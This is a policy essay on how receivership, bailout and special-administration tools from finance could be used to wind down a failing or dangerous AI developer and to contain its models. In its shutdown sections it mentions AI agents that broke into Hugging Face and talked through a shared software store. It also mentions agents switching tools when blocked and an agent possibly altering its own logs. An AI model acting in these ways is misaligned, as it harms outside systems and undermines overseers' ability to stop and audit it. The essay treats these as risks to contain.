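Orderly liquidation authority is the power under Title II to put a failing financial company into federal receivership outside bankruptcy. In most cases, two thirds of the Fed's board and two thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the president.

To use Title II, the Treasury Secretary must find that the company has defaulted or is in danger of defaulting, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. The benefit to financial stability must also justify the harm to creditors and shareholders. The Secretary has to consider whether using Title II would limit the damage, what it would cost the Treasury, and whether it would encourage other companies to take more risks.

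If the company's directors agree, the FDIC takes over. If they refuse, the Secretary asks a federal judge in Washington for approval, in secret to avoid starting a run. The judge can reject the request only if the Secretary was arbitrary in concluding that the company was a financial company and was in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the FDIC becomes receiver automatically. The company can appeal, but the receivership continues in the meantime.

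A 24-hour hearing would suit some AI cases better than others. A judge could quickly check whether a developer had missed its computing bill or would do so next week. It would be much harder to decide in a day whether the developer owed more than its model weights were worth.

As receiver, the FDIC gains the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and managers. It must remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure, and it can try to recover up to two years of their pay. It can sell assets without the shareholders' or creditors' consent and cancel expensive contracts. For 90 days, most business partners can't end their contracts without its permission. This would stop a cloud provider from abruptly cutting off a failed developer, though the receiver would have to pay for the computing it used.

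The FDIC can keep essential services going by setting up a bridge company, which takes over the parts of the failed company worth saving. Shareholders and most unsecured creditors keep their claims on the old company and absorb its losses. A bridge company can last for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. At an AI developer, it could take the weights, the customers and the computing contracts it needed, and offer the staff new jobs. If the developer had committed to spend $80 billion on data centres that nobody now wanted, that commitment would stay with the old company.

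The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to pay for a liquidation without a new appropriation. It repays the loan by selling the failed company's assets. If that doesn't raise enough, it first recovers money from creditors who received more than they would have in an ordinary liquidation, and then charges a levy on large financial companies. The FDIC normally has five years to collect what it needs, and the law does not allow taxpayers to bear the loss.

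### How much could a receiver borrow against model weights?

Title II ties the FDIC's borrowing limit to the failed company's assets. During the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the assets shown in the company's latest accounts. After that, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, and the FDIC must agree a repayment plan with Treasury. The later limit is usually higher for a bank, whose loans and bonds have market prices or at least a schedule of payments. For an AI developer, it could be higher or lower, depending on how the model weights are valued.

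Suppose a copy of Title II applied to a developer with $100 billion of assets in its accounts, made up of $30 billion in chips, buildings and cash and $70 billion in weights and other technology. The receiver could borrow $10 billion in the first month. That would be more than enough for the developer in the earlier bridge-loan example, which needed $1.6 billion a month without training, or $4 billion with it.

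The table shows what could happen on day 31. The last column assumes that $25 billion worth of the chips already secure other loans, so they can't help repay this one.

| Fair value of weights and technology | Borrowing limit if no assets are pledged | Borrowing limit if $25 billion of chips are pledged |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $90 billion | $67.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |
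| Nothing | $27 billion | $4.5 billion |

In the worst case, the limit falls from $10 billion to $4.5 billion overnight. A receiver who had already borrowed $6 billion could then borrow no more and might have to sell the weights in a hurry.

The receiver could also run short of money in the first month. Accounting rules usually leave out most of the value of technology that a company developed itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic developed theirs. If the accounts left out the weights entirely, they would show only $30 billion of assets, so the receiver could borrow $3 billion. That would pay for a month of inference and security but not for continued training.

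A high valuation is risky too. A receiver who needs money has a reason to accept an optimistic estimate of the weights' sale price, and a competitor could make the weights obsolete before they are sold. It would be safer to base the limit on the cost of running the essential services, because nobody would need to value the weights first. In this example, 180 days of those costs, excluding training, would set the limit at $9.6 billion.

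### Why officials have never used Title II

The best test of Dodd-Frank's plans so far came in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had about $200 billion of assets. The year before, it had submitted a living will that described several ways to close it with little disruption. It announced on a Wednesday that it needed to raise money, and regulators closed it that Friday. By Sunday, they had promised to protect all of its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and the Fed had created an emergency lending programme for banks. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

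Zhang thinks officials abandoned their plans partly because Dodd-Frank deals with one company at a time. Closing one bank in an orderly way does not reassure depositors at other banks, but guaranteeing every depositor's money might. He also thinks officials are afraid to try an untested tool in an emergency, when they don't know how far the panic will spread and influential people are pressing them for a rescue. David Sacks, who ruled out a federal bailout for AI developers in 2025, was one of the investors who publicly demanded protection for all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors.

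Silicon Valley Bank is weaker evidence about Title II than Zhang suggests, because Title II does not cover insured banks and officials could have used it only on the bank's parent company. His example of Credit Suisse is stronger. The Swiss financial regulator had described the bank's emergency plans as ready to use, and an international review later found that the authorities could have carried out a planned resolution. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, with $108 billion from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses.

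A version of the Dodd-Frank powers for AI developers might have the same problems. A receiver could probably handle one badly managed developer. But if investors lost confidence in the whole industry, officials would be tempted to announce a broad guarantee, and they would have no deposit insurance fund to pay for it.

Zhang's solution is to give officials more practice. The FDIC closes ordinary banks confidently because more than 3,500 have failed since 1933. He proposes lowering the threshold for Dodd-Frank's resolution rules from $250 billion of assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Officials could then practise on companies whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic. There are too few frontier AI developers for this to work the same way, so a new agency would have to practise on smaller AI companies and run realistic exercises.

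Living wills could be useful even if officials never followed one exactly. Zhang doubts that writing them makes banks much safer, but an AI developer's living will could list every copy of its weights, the people who can access them, and the contracts needed to keep inference running. An accurate list would help any receiver, judge or buyer.

### The Won't Get Fooled Again Act

The fullest proposal for copying Dodd-Frank is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a report from the progressive think tank New Consensus. The proposal would create a council to designate "systemically important technology institutions". The council would consider a company's size, whether hospitals, banks or government agencies depended on it, and how easily its customers could switch to something else.

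A new technology receiver would take over a designated company that was failing or likely to fail. It would remove the managers and keep the services running, much as the FDIC does with a bridge company. The FDIC must eventually sell or close a failed company, but the technology receiver would convert it permanently into a public institution. A frontier AI developer would become a nonprofit research institute, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN and focused on safety research and publicly available models. A failed data-centre operator would become a public utility that rented out computing power.

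New Consensus would also let the receiver issue preservation orders forbidding the company to delete code, data or weights, even if a contract required deletion when the company became insolvent. This would stop managers from destroying evidence or valuable technology, but it could also block the easiest way to make a dangerous model safe. The receiver would therefore need the power to delete surplus copies, and sometimes every copy.

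The government would pay for the company's physical assets at their current liquidation value and for patents and software that had already earned revenue, minus the company's debts. It would pay nothing for expected growth. Suppose a developer had chips now worth $12 billion, revenue-earning software worth $8 billion and debts of $25 billion. Its debts would exceed its assets by $5 billion, so shareholders would receive nothing.

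That formula could undervalue a developer's most important asset. If the same company had an unreleased model that a buyer would pay $40 billion for, the formula would still count the model as worthless. Shareholders could argue that their company was worth $35 billion and that the Fifth Amendment entitled them to its market value. Their case would be particularly strong if officials had acted because the company was likely to fail, before it ran out of money.

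The proposal would also protect some lenders, despite its harsh treatment of shareholders. The government would take on the company's senior debt, so banks holding that debt might expect repayment even from a reckless developer. That expectation is the moral hazard the plan is supposed to prevent.

### Would it work for a dangerous developer?

A solvent developer could do a great deal of harm without triggering the plan. The technology receiver could act only if a company was failing or likely to fail, and Title II also requires a company to be in default or in danger of it. New Consensus proposes charging higher premiums to companies with dangerous models or poor safety records, which might encourage them to be more careful. But a premium would not stop a developer with plenty of cash from releasing a model that helped criminals make weapons. To block the release, officials would need a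 separate power to order a halt, such as the emergency shutdown powers proposed in Congress.

Simply adding "dangerous conduct" to the list of triggers would create problems. A judge might check an unpaid bill within 24 hours, but experts could disagree for weeks about what a model's test results meant. Officials could also misuse a vague safety trigger to seize a company whose political views they disliked. A law would have to name specific events, such as an uncontained theft of weights or a refusal to obey a safety order, and it should let officials try a narrower order before seizing the company.

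Staffing would be another difficulty. The report suggests making the technology receiver either a new agency or an independent division of the FDIC. The FDIC's staff know how to pay creditors and sell a company, but not how to shut down AI agents or find out who has copied a model. The new public institutes could offer salaries tied to private-sector pay, but the plan would cap these at a reasonable multiple of the median worker's. With that cap, they might be unable to match the tens of millions of dollars that leading researchers can earn elsewhere. The receiver could keep some of the failed company's engineers and hire others on standby contracts before an emergency.

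Open research access might be the most dangerous part of New Consensus's plan, which would let academic and nonprofit researchers use the failed developer's weights under strict safety protocols. If 200 universities received their own copies, officials would have to guard 200 more places, and a thief would need to breach only one. Someone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

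Researchers could do much of the same work without having their own copies of the weights. The institute could keep the model on its own machines and let approved researchers run experiments there, with limits on what they could export. It could release older or less capable models more freely after testing them. This would be slower and give the institute more control over what outsiders could study, but it would be far less risky.

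### Which companies should a new law cover?

A copy of Dodd-Frank would need something to replace the 85 percent test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that safety law should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. The paper's example of such a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or planned to in the current one.

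One proposal would base the threshold on a company's spending rather than on the computing power used to train a model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many larger ones at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the usual computing threshold. Companies can also make a model more capable by giving it longer to work on each answer, or by combining many small models. A company's spending changes less quickly, and officials can check it in the accounts.

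Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many dangers come from how a company behaves. It might fail to vet employees, poorly protect a secret training method, or let an unsafe model help build the next one. They compare this to banking, where a safe product can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail. By contrast, a drugmaker's conduct rarely makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

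This argument is convincing for supervision and even more so for a receivership, because a receiver takes over a company's staff, contracts and computers along with its models. But a spending test could fail when a developer runs out of money. The developer might stop research and spend less than $1 billion the following year, while still owning dangerous weights. An investor who bought those weights and only sold access to them might never be covered. The law should keep applying until officials confirm that the weights are secure or gone, and it should also apply to anyone who acquires them.

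A high threshold conflicts somewhat with Zhang's advice to practise on smaller companies. Congress could resolve this by requiring living wills from only the largest developers and letting the receiver handle smaller AI companies that ask for help.

### Could the industry pay for its own failures?

Dodd-Frank spreads any loss from a failure across large financial companies, but an AI levy would have far fewer companies to charge. If a receivership lost $4.8 billion, four surviving developers of equal size would each owe $1.2 billion, which a healthy one could afford. If the government had also taken on $50 billion of debt that it could not recover, each would owe another $12.5 billion, perhaps during the same crisis that caused the failure.

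New Consensus would raise much of the money beforehand through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, along with premiums from designated companies. Five developers paying $200 million a year each could build a $4.8 billion fund in about five years. A fund that size could keep a failed developer running for a while, but it could not also repay large lenders.

The report's revenue estimate for its separate bank levy appears too high, so Congress would need to check the numbers carefully. According to the report, a 0.05 percent surcharge on the largest banks' deposits would raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. That would require at least $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

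A levy could also compensate the victims of an accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, its competitors should have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on state insurance guaranty funds, which use money from other insurers to pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

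Suppose an accident caused $125 billion of damage, about as much as Hurricane Katrina, and the developer responsible could pay only $25 billion. A competitor with 40 percent of the remaining industry's estimated risk would owe $40 billion of the $100 billion shortfall. This would give developers a strong reason to watch one another and share safety tools, but it could also bankrupt a competitor that had done nothing wrong. No group of AI companies could cover damage on the scale of the Covid pandemic, which one estimate put at $16 trillion for the United States.

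Developers would need legal protection to cooperate in this way, especially since consumers have already sued several of them over an alleged agreement to slow down. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. Congress would have to draft it narrowly, so that companies could share safety tools and inspect each other's precautions but not fix prices.

Guaranty funds normally pay only after an insurer becomes insolvent, so that managers can't rely on competitors' money before their own runs out. Friedman thinks this may be the wrong rule for AI, because letting a developer fail could scatter its safety researchers or send its technology to a less careful owner. He suggests that the law could instead require competitors to contribute once damages reach a fixed amount, or when an official decides they must, and that the responsible company could have to repay them over time. Such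 a loan could keep a developer solvent after an accident, and officials could require it in return to secure its model weights and stop the work that caused the harm.

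## How could a developer's dangerous work be shut down while its services continue?

Any rescue has to stop the dangerous work without cutting off the hospitals and businesses that use the developer's other models. In 2008 officials separated the worst parts of financial firms from the rest in two ways. At Citigroup they guaranteed a designated pool of assets that stayed inside the company. At Bear Stearns and AIG they moved assets into new companies, which held and gradually sold them.

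### Two ways to separate bad assets

Late on Sunday, November 23, 2008, Citigroup agreed to a government guarantee on $301 billion of its loans and securities, along with $20 billion of new capital. The guaranteed assets stayed on its books. *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), a report by the rescue fund's inspector general (SIGTARP), sets out who would pay if they lost value.

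| Losses on the pool | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| First $39.5 billion | Citigroup |
| Next $5.6 billion | Treasury 90 percent, Citigroup 10 percent |
| Next $11.1 billion | FDIC 90 percent, Citigroup 10 percent |
| Anything more | New York Fed 90 percent, through a loan secured only by the pool, and Citigroup 10 percent |

If the pool had lost $50 billion, Citigroup would have paid about $40.6 billion, Treasury $5 billion and the FDIC $4.4 billion. Citigroup had asked the government to cover every loss. Officials expected losses of about $37 billion, in which case the government would pay nothing. One New York Fed official said the deal worked by convincing investors that the government was taking the risk, "even though the risk really remained with Citigroup".

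The government charged Citigroup about $7 billion in preferred shares for the guarantee, never had to pay a claim, and made more than $12 billion on its Citigroup investments. But the deal did not solve the company's problems, and within months the government had to restructure its investment, becoming the largest shareholder. SIGTARP concluded that the rescue encouraged other large banks to take risks.

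Citigroup and the government took almost a year to settle which assets were in the pool. Citigroup's computer systems could not produce a full list, and about $102 billion of its first selection dropped out, mostly because those assets did not meet the government's rules. They agreed on the final list on November 17, 2009, 36 days before the guarantee ended.

The new companies were all called Maiden Lane. The first bought the Bear Stearns mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want, and the other two bought mortgage assets linked to AIG. Maiden Lane III borrowed $24.3 billion from the New York Fed and $5 billion from AIG. It paid banks for securities that AIG had insured, which reduced what AIG might have to pay out (Associated Press' *AIG repaid for $5 billion loan made to bailout fund* (2012)). The three companies could wait for prices to recover, and by June 2012 they had repaid the New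 York Fed with interest. According to the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions*, the second gained about $2.8 billion, and the third later gained about $6.6 billion.

Officials considered a similar company for Citigroup but rejected the idea because they would first have had to agree on a price for assets that hardly anyone was trading.

### When the dangerous asset is the valuable one

A bank's managers are usually glad to get rid of its worst assets because they lose money, but a developer's most dangerous model may be the one its customers want most. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its safety policy. Three weeks later, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced hacking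 abilities, and it regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026).

A guarantee like Citigroup's would do little for safety, because it pays for losses but leaves the assets with the same managers. Officials could adapt it by compensating a developer for some of the sales it lost by shelving a model. But this would reward companies for building models that were too dangerous to sell.

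The Maiden Lane companies are a better precedent because they took assets away from their previous owners. But they were supposed to recover as much money as they could, and a company that held dangerous weights would need different instructions. Its first duty would be to guard the weights, and it would need its own budget so that it never had to sell a model to pay its staff.

A developer can also isolate a model without moving it to another company. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and put the model in test environments with limited network access. OpenAI continued to develop Astra and decided for itself which precautions were enough. Officials who used this method at a developer they distrusted would need their own staff inside the company.

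### Dividing up a developer

The table assumes that Congress has created two posts. An administrator runs the company and pays its bills, while a safety authority decides what happens to dangerous models. The administrator could be a conservator, a receiver or the head of a bridge company. The two posts should be separate because an administrator who is short of cash will be tempted to sell the most valuable model.

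| Part of the company | At first | Later | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and training runs | Stop the work and lock away the weights, code and research notes | Destroy surplus copies, and transfer a model only to an owner with strong security | Safety authority |
| Released models that customers depend on | Keep the safest version that can do the job | Transfer it to a buyer | Administrator, but the safety authority can refuse |
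| Computing contracts | Keep those needed for inference and security | Transfer these to the buyer and end the rest | Administrator |
| User data | Keep it, but restrict access | Transfer what the service needs, and destroy the rest once investigators have finished | Administrator, under a court's supervision |
| Safety and security staff | Keep them, with extra pay | Transfer them with the models they guard | Administrator, but the safety authority must approve dismissals |

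Computing contracts are the easiest part to divide, because one chip can usually replace another of the same kind. User data is harder, because customers may want the company to delete their conversations, but those conversations could show who used a model for an attack.

### How Britain kept Bulb's customers supplied

Britain already has this kind of administrator for energy companies. When a small supplier fails, the regulator normally moves its customers to another supplier. *The energy supplier market*, a National Audit Office report, describes this process and the alternative, special administration, which Britain first used for Bulb in November 2021. Bulb had about 1.5 million customers, and wholesale energy prices had risen above what the regulator allowed it to charge.

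An ordinary administrator tries to recover money for creditors, whereas a special administrator's main duty is to keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost. The government can lend the money to do this. Bulb's customers kept their supply, and the government sold the business to a competitor, Octopus Energy, in late 2022.

The cost was hard to predict because it depended on energy prices. In March 2022 official forecasters expected it to be £2.2 billion over two years. By November their forecast was £6.5 billion, according to City AM's *Cost of bailing out failed firm Bulb Energy balloons to £6.5bn*. Prices then fell. Public funding had reached £3.02 billion by the end of January 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). In 2024 Octopus agreed to repay nearly £3 billion. The energy department's top official said this would recover about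 99 percent of what the government was owed, though the final figure would not be known until the administration ended. The government planned to recover any shortfall from energy customers.

A similar rescue would probably be harder at an AI developer. Bulb sold the same gas and electricity as its competitors, and other companies owned the pipes and wires. An AI developer's administrator would have to keep a particular model running on rented machines. In the earlier bridge-loan example, inference and other non-training costs exceeded revenue by $1.6 billion a month, so a year of special administration would cost $19.2 billion. The administrator could limit service to essential customers, but would then lose the income from everyone else.

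Even so, a law like Britain's would let an administrator put continued service ahead of creditors, which a bankruptcy judge generally can't do.

### The first 72 hours

Nobody has tried the following plan, which combines steps companies have taken separately, usually by choice and while they had plenty of money. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found none that set out the order in which to shut a system down.

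Officials should begin by halting the dangerous training runs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that pausing a run is technically simple and most of the delay comes from getting permission. It proposes letting even junior technical staff stop a run at once, while leaving the final decision on restarting it to the board. In a takeover, the safety authority would make that decision. If training cost $2.4 billion a month, as in the earlier example, a mistaken three-day halt would waste up to $240 million, far less than the harm a dangerous model could do.

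A developer can pause training without closing its service. In 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training but kept its service open while it strengthened its security and monitoring (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). But OpenAI itself chose which training to pause.

AI agents are harder to stop than a training run. If engineers stop the model from answering, instructions it has already sent may still take effect. If they block one tool, the agent's program may try another. Engineers should probably cut the agents' access to outside systems and to one another first, then stop the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had communicated through a shared store of software components, so engineers should check for unexpected channels like this. They should normally leave the power on, because a sudden cut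 can destroy the records of what happened, but they should cut it if an attack is under way and nothing else works.

Meanwhile, security staff should block all exports of weights and list every known copy. Access should require approval from both the company and the safety authority. Staff should act quickly, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), and would fit on a portable drive. On the first day, the administrator should also offer retention pay to the few dozen engineers needed for this work.

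Hospitals and public bodies should keep access to an older model throughout the shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can withdraw some models while keeping others available. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an order to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available. This was an easy case because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

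### The first 30 days

The administrator should next decide which customers can't manage without the service. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as assessing urgent patients or authorising payments. If they had planned for this, the administrator could prioritise the few tasks for which they had no substitute.

Customers who use the withdrawn model should move to an older one or to a competitor. Chips no longer needed for training could supply some of the extra computing power. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, so the administrator should keep only one or two older models available.

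During the same month, outside experts should check the list of copies against access records, storage systems and cloud bills. The safety authority should also test the older model, since its age does not guarantee that it is safe.

### Six months, and the decision to delete

By the sixth month, the administrator should have found a buyer for the service or moved most customers elsewhere. The safety authority would then have to decide whether to delete the dangerous model.

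Investigators may need the weights as evidence, and researchers could use them to develop defences. But somebody would have to guard every remaining copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it could take many years to build security that would stop the most capable governments from stealing weights, so a copy that officials decided to keep in the sixth month would have weaker protection than it needed.

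If tests showed that the model could help cause mass deaths, the safety authority should delete it once investigators had what they needed. If the danger were less severe, the authority could keep one copy offline and review the decision each year. Deletion is irreversible, so officials shouldn't delete the model in the first few days unless they think the weights are about to be stolen and they can't prevent it.

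Existing promises and proposals do not settle when to delete a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which allows deletion as a last resort, but criticises it for not specifying what would trigger deletion. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so the promise would no longer apply if it closed. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a developer to preserve a model's weights after an emergency order, but sets no end date for that duty.

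### What could go wrong

Officials trying to delete a model might miss a copy, because training spreads copies across many chips and employees or business partners may have others. *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, since officials could not prove they had destroyed every copy even if they had. It recommends monitoring the developer's inference to check that nobody is running the model, but this would not catch a thief who ran it on someone else's machines.

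The old and new models may not be separate. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable 5 had extra filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. If officials had shut down only Mythos 5, the same weights would have kept running as Fable 5. An older service could also share passwords, storage or software with the dangerous work. If the newest model had written some of that software, engineers would need to check it for hidden flaws before relying on it.

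A cloud provider might stop the service because the developer owed it money or because it feared liability. The administrator should promise to pay for computing from the first day, and a new law could copy Title II's 90-day limit on ending contracts. Perez found no law that makes the companies behind an AI service help one another shut it down safely. He compares this with the response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

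Managers might delete records that could incriminate them, and an agent might alter its own logs if it has access to them. Routine deletion could also destroy some evidence. Anthropic, for example, introduced a 30-day retention period for customer data from Fable 5, so investigators who arrived five weeks after an attack might find that data already gone. The safety authority should therefore suspend all deletion in the first hours and copy the logs to a system that neither the company's managers nor its agents can change.

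## Do nonprofit control and public-benefit status stand in the way of a rescue?

In 2008 officials negotiated with boards that answered to shareholders, most of whom wanted to limit their losses. A charity appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Officials would need the cooperation of the charity or the trust for several kinds of rescue and could not simply buy it. But both bodies also have safety powers that nobody at Lehman or AIG had, which could help officials deal with a dangerous developer.

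### How a charity came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". But under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

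In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled it. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if OpenAI's value rose far enough. Microsoft held 27 percent. Both percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold more shares.

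OpenAI's foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that lets it appoint and remove every director regardless of how much of the company it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, lists other decisions that need the foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling material assets, and issuing most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.

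The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two.

OpenAI may still change this structure before it goes public. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a listing (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The foundation would have to approve any change that weakened its special shares and notify California first.

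### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
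| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. Their majority lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Directors' terms would then lengthen to three years, with staggered elections (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*), which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

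Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power gradually. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this would rise to three. By October 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven, but one of those four seats was empty and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled that seat.

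The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, but they are not completely separate from its management. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that one trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

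### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of nonprofit control or public-benefit status. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet's board answers to shareholders, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes. Officials would have fewer people to persuade, but none of those people has a legal duty to put the public's safety ahead of Alphabet's profits.

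A developer can also give up its public-benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024. In Delaware, a simple majority of the votes is enough to drop it, unless the company's charter requires more. OpenAI could not drop its status without the foundation's consent.

### Could the government buy control?

If the government took a stake in OpenAI as large as its 79.9 percent stake in AIG, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent holding would shrink to about 5 percent, but the foundation would still appoint every director. The foundation would have to approve in writing any government shares that carried a vote on directors. It would also have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or giving up its sole right to appoint directors.

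The foundation's directors could lawfully accept such a large dilution if the alternative was worse. If a rescue left OpenAI worth $100 billion, the foundation's 5 percent would be worth $5 billion, whereas in a bankruptcy it might get nothing. The directors would find it harder to justify giving up control, because their duty is to the mission and not only to the value of the foundation's shares.

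A government investment would buy even less control at Anthropic. With 80 percent of the Class A shares, the government would have about 40 percent of the general votes. The founders would still outvote it with their single share, and the trust would still choose most of the board, so the government might own most of the company without electing any directors.

Officials would therefore have to ask the founders and the trust to give up some of their power. The founders would have a reason to negotiate because each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion when the company listed. The trustees have no shares to lose, so officials would have to convince them that a rescue served the trust's purpose.

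A loan would avoid most of these problems. The California memorandum does not list borrowing among the decisions that need the foundation's approval, and a loan agreement could include the safety vetoes that officials wanted. But a developer's directors would be unwise to sign the agreement without the support of the foundation or the trust, because it could replace them.

For the same reason, Congress would have to add wording to a takeover law modelled on Fannie Mae's to specify whether the conservator acquired the powers attached to special shares held by a charity, a trust or the founders. It would make sense to transfer the power to appoint directors but leave OpenAI's safety committee independent, so that a conservator short of cash could not overrule it.

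### Could the directors refuse the highest bid?

Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware courts have expected directors who sell control of an ordinary company to get the best price they reasonably can. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. Delaware law protects their decisions about balancing profit and public purpose if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a choice that nobody of sound judgment would approve.

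In the earlier bankruptcy example, one bidder offered $12 billion and a bidder with much better security offered $11 billion. Outside bankruptcy, Anthropic's directors could probably accept the lower bid if they documented why that bidder would guard the model weights better. OpenAI's directors could argue that the law did not even allow them to consider the extra $1 billion, because choosing who holds the weights is a security decision. Shareholders would reply that selling a company is a financial decision, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

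Shareholders can sue over how directors balanced competing interests only if together they own at least 2 percent of the company or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Many of Anthropic's investors own that much. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the company's purpose is to benefit them.

Directors would have less freedom once the company was in bankruptcy, because they would have to protect creditors, who never agreed to accept less money for the sake of the mission.

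Existing agreements may also limit who can buy. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has accepted a 12 percent cap on its stake in Anthropic. The two companies would have to change that agreement before a full merger.

### Can creditors force a charity into bankruptcy?

Under Section 303(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, creditors can't force a corporation into bankruptcy if it is not "a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation." This protects the OpenAI Foundation, but not the company it controls, which is a business and owes the computing bills.

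If the foundation chose to file for bankruptcy itself, several sections would protect its property:

- Sections 363(d) and 541(f) allow it to sell or transfer property only as charity law outside bankruptcy permits.
- Section 1129(a)(16) applies the same limit to a reorganisation plan.
- Section 1112(c) stops a judge from converting its Chapter 11 case into a Chapter 7 liquidation unless it asks.

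State attorneys general have a right to be heard on these transfers. That right would be useful mainly for stopping the foundation's creditors from selling its special shares, and with them control of OpenAI, to the highest bidder. It would not protect model weights that belonged to the company.

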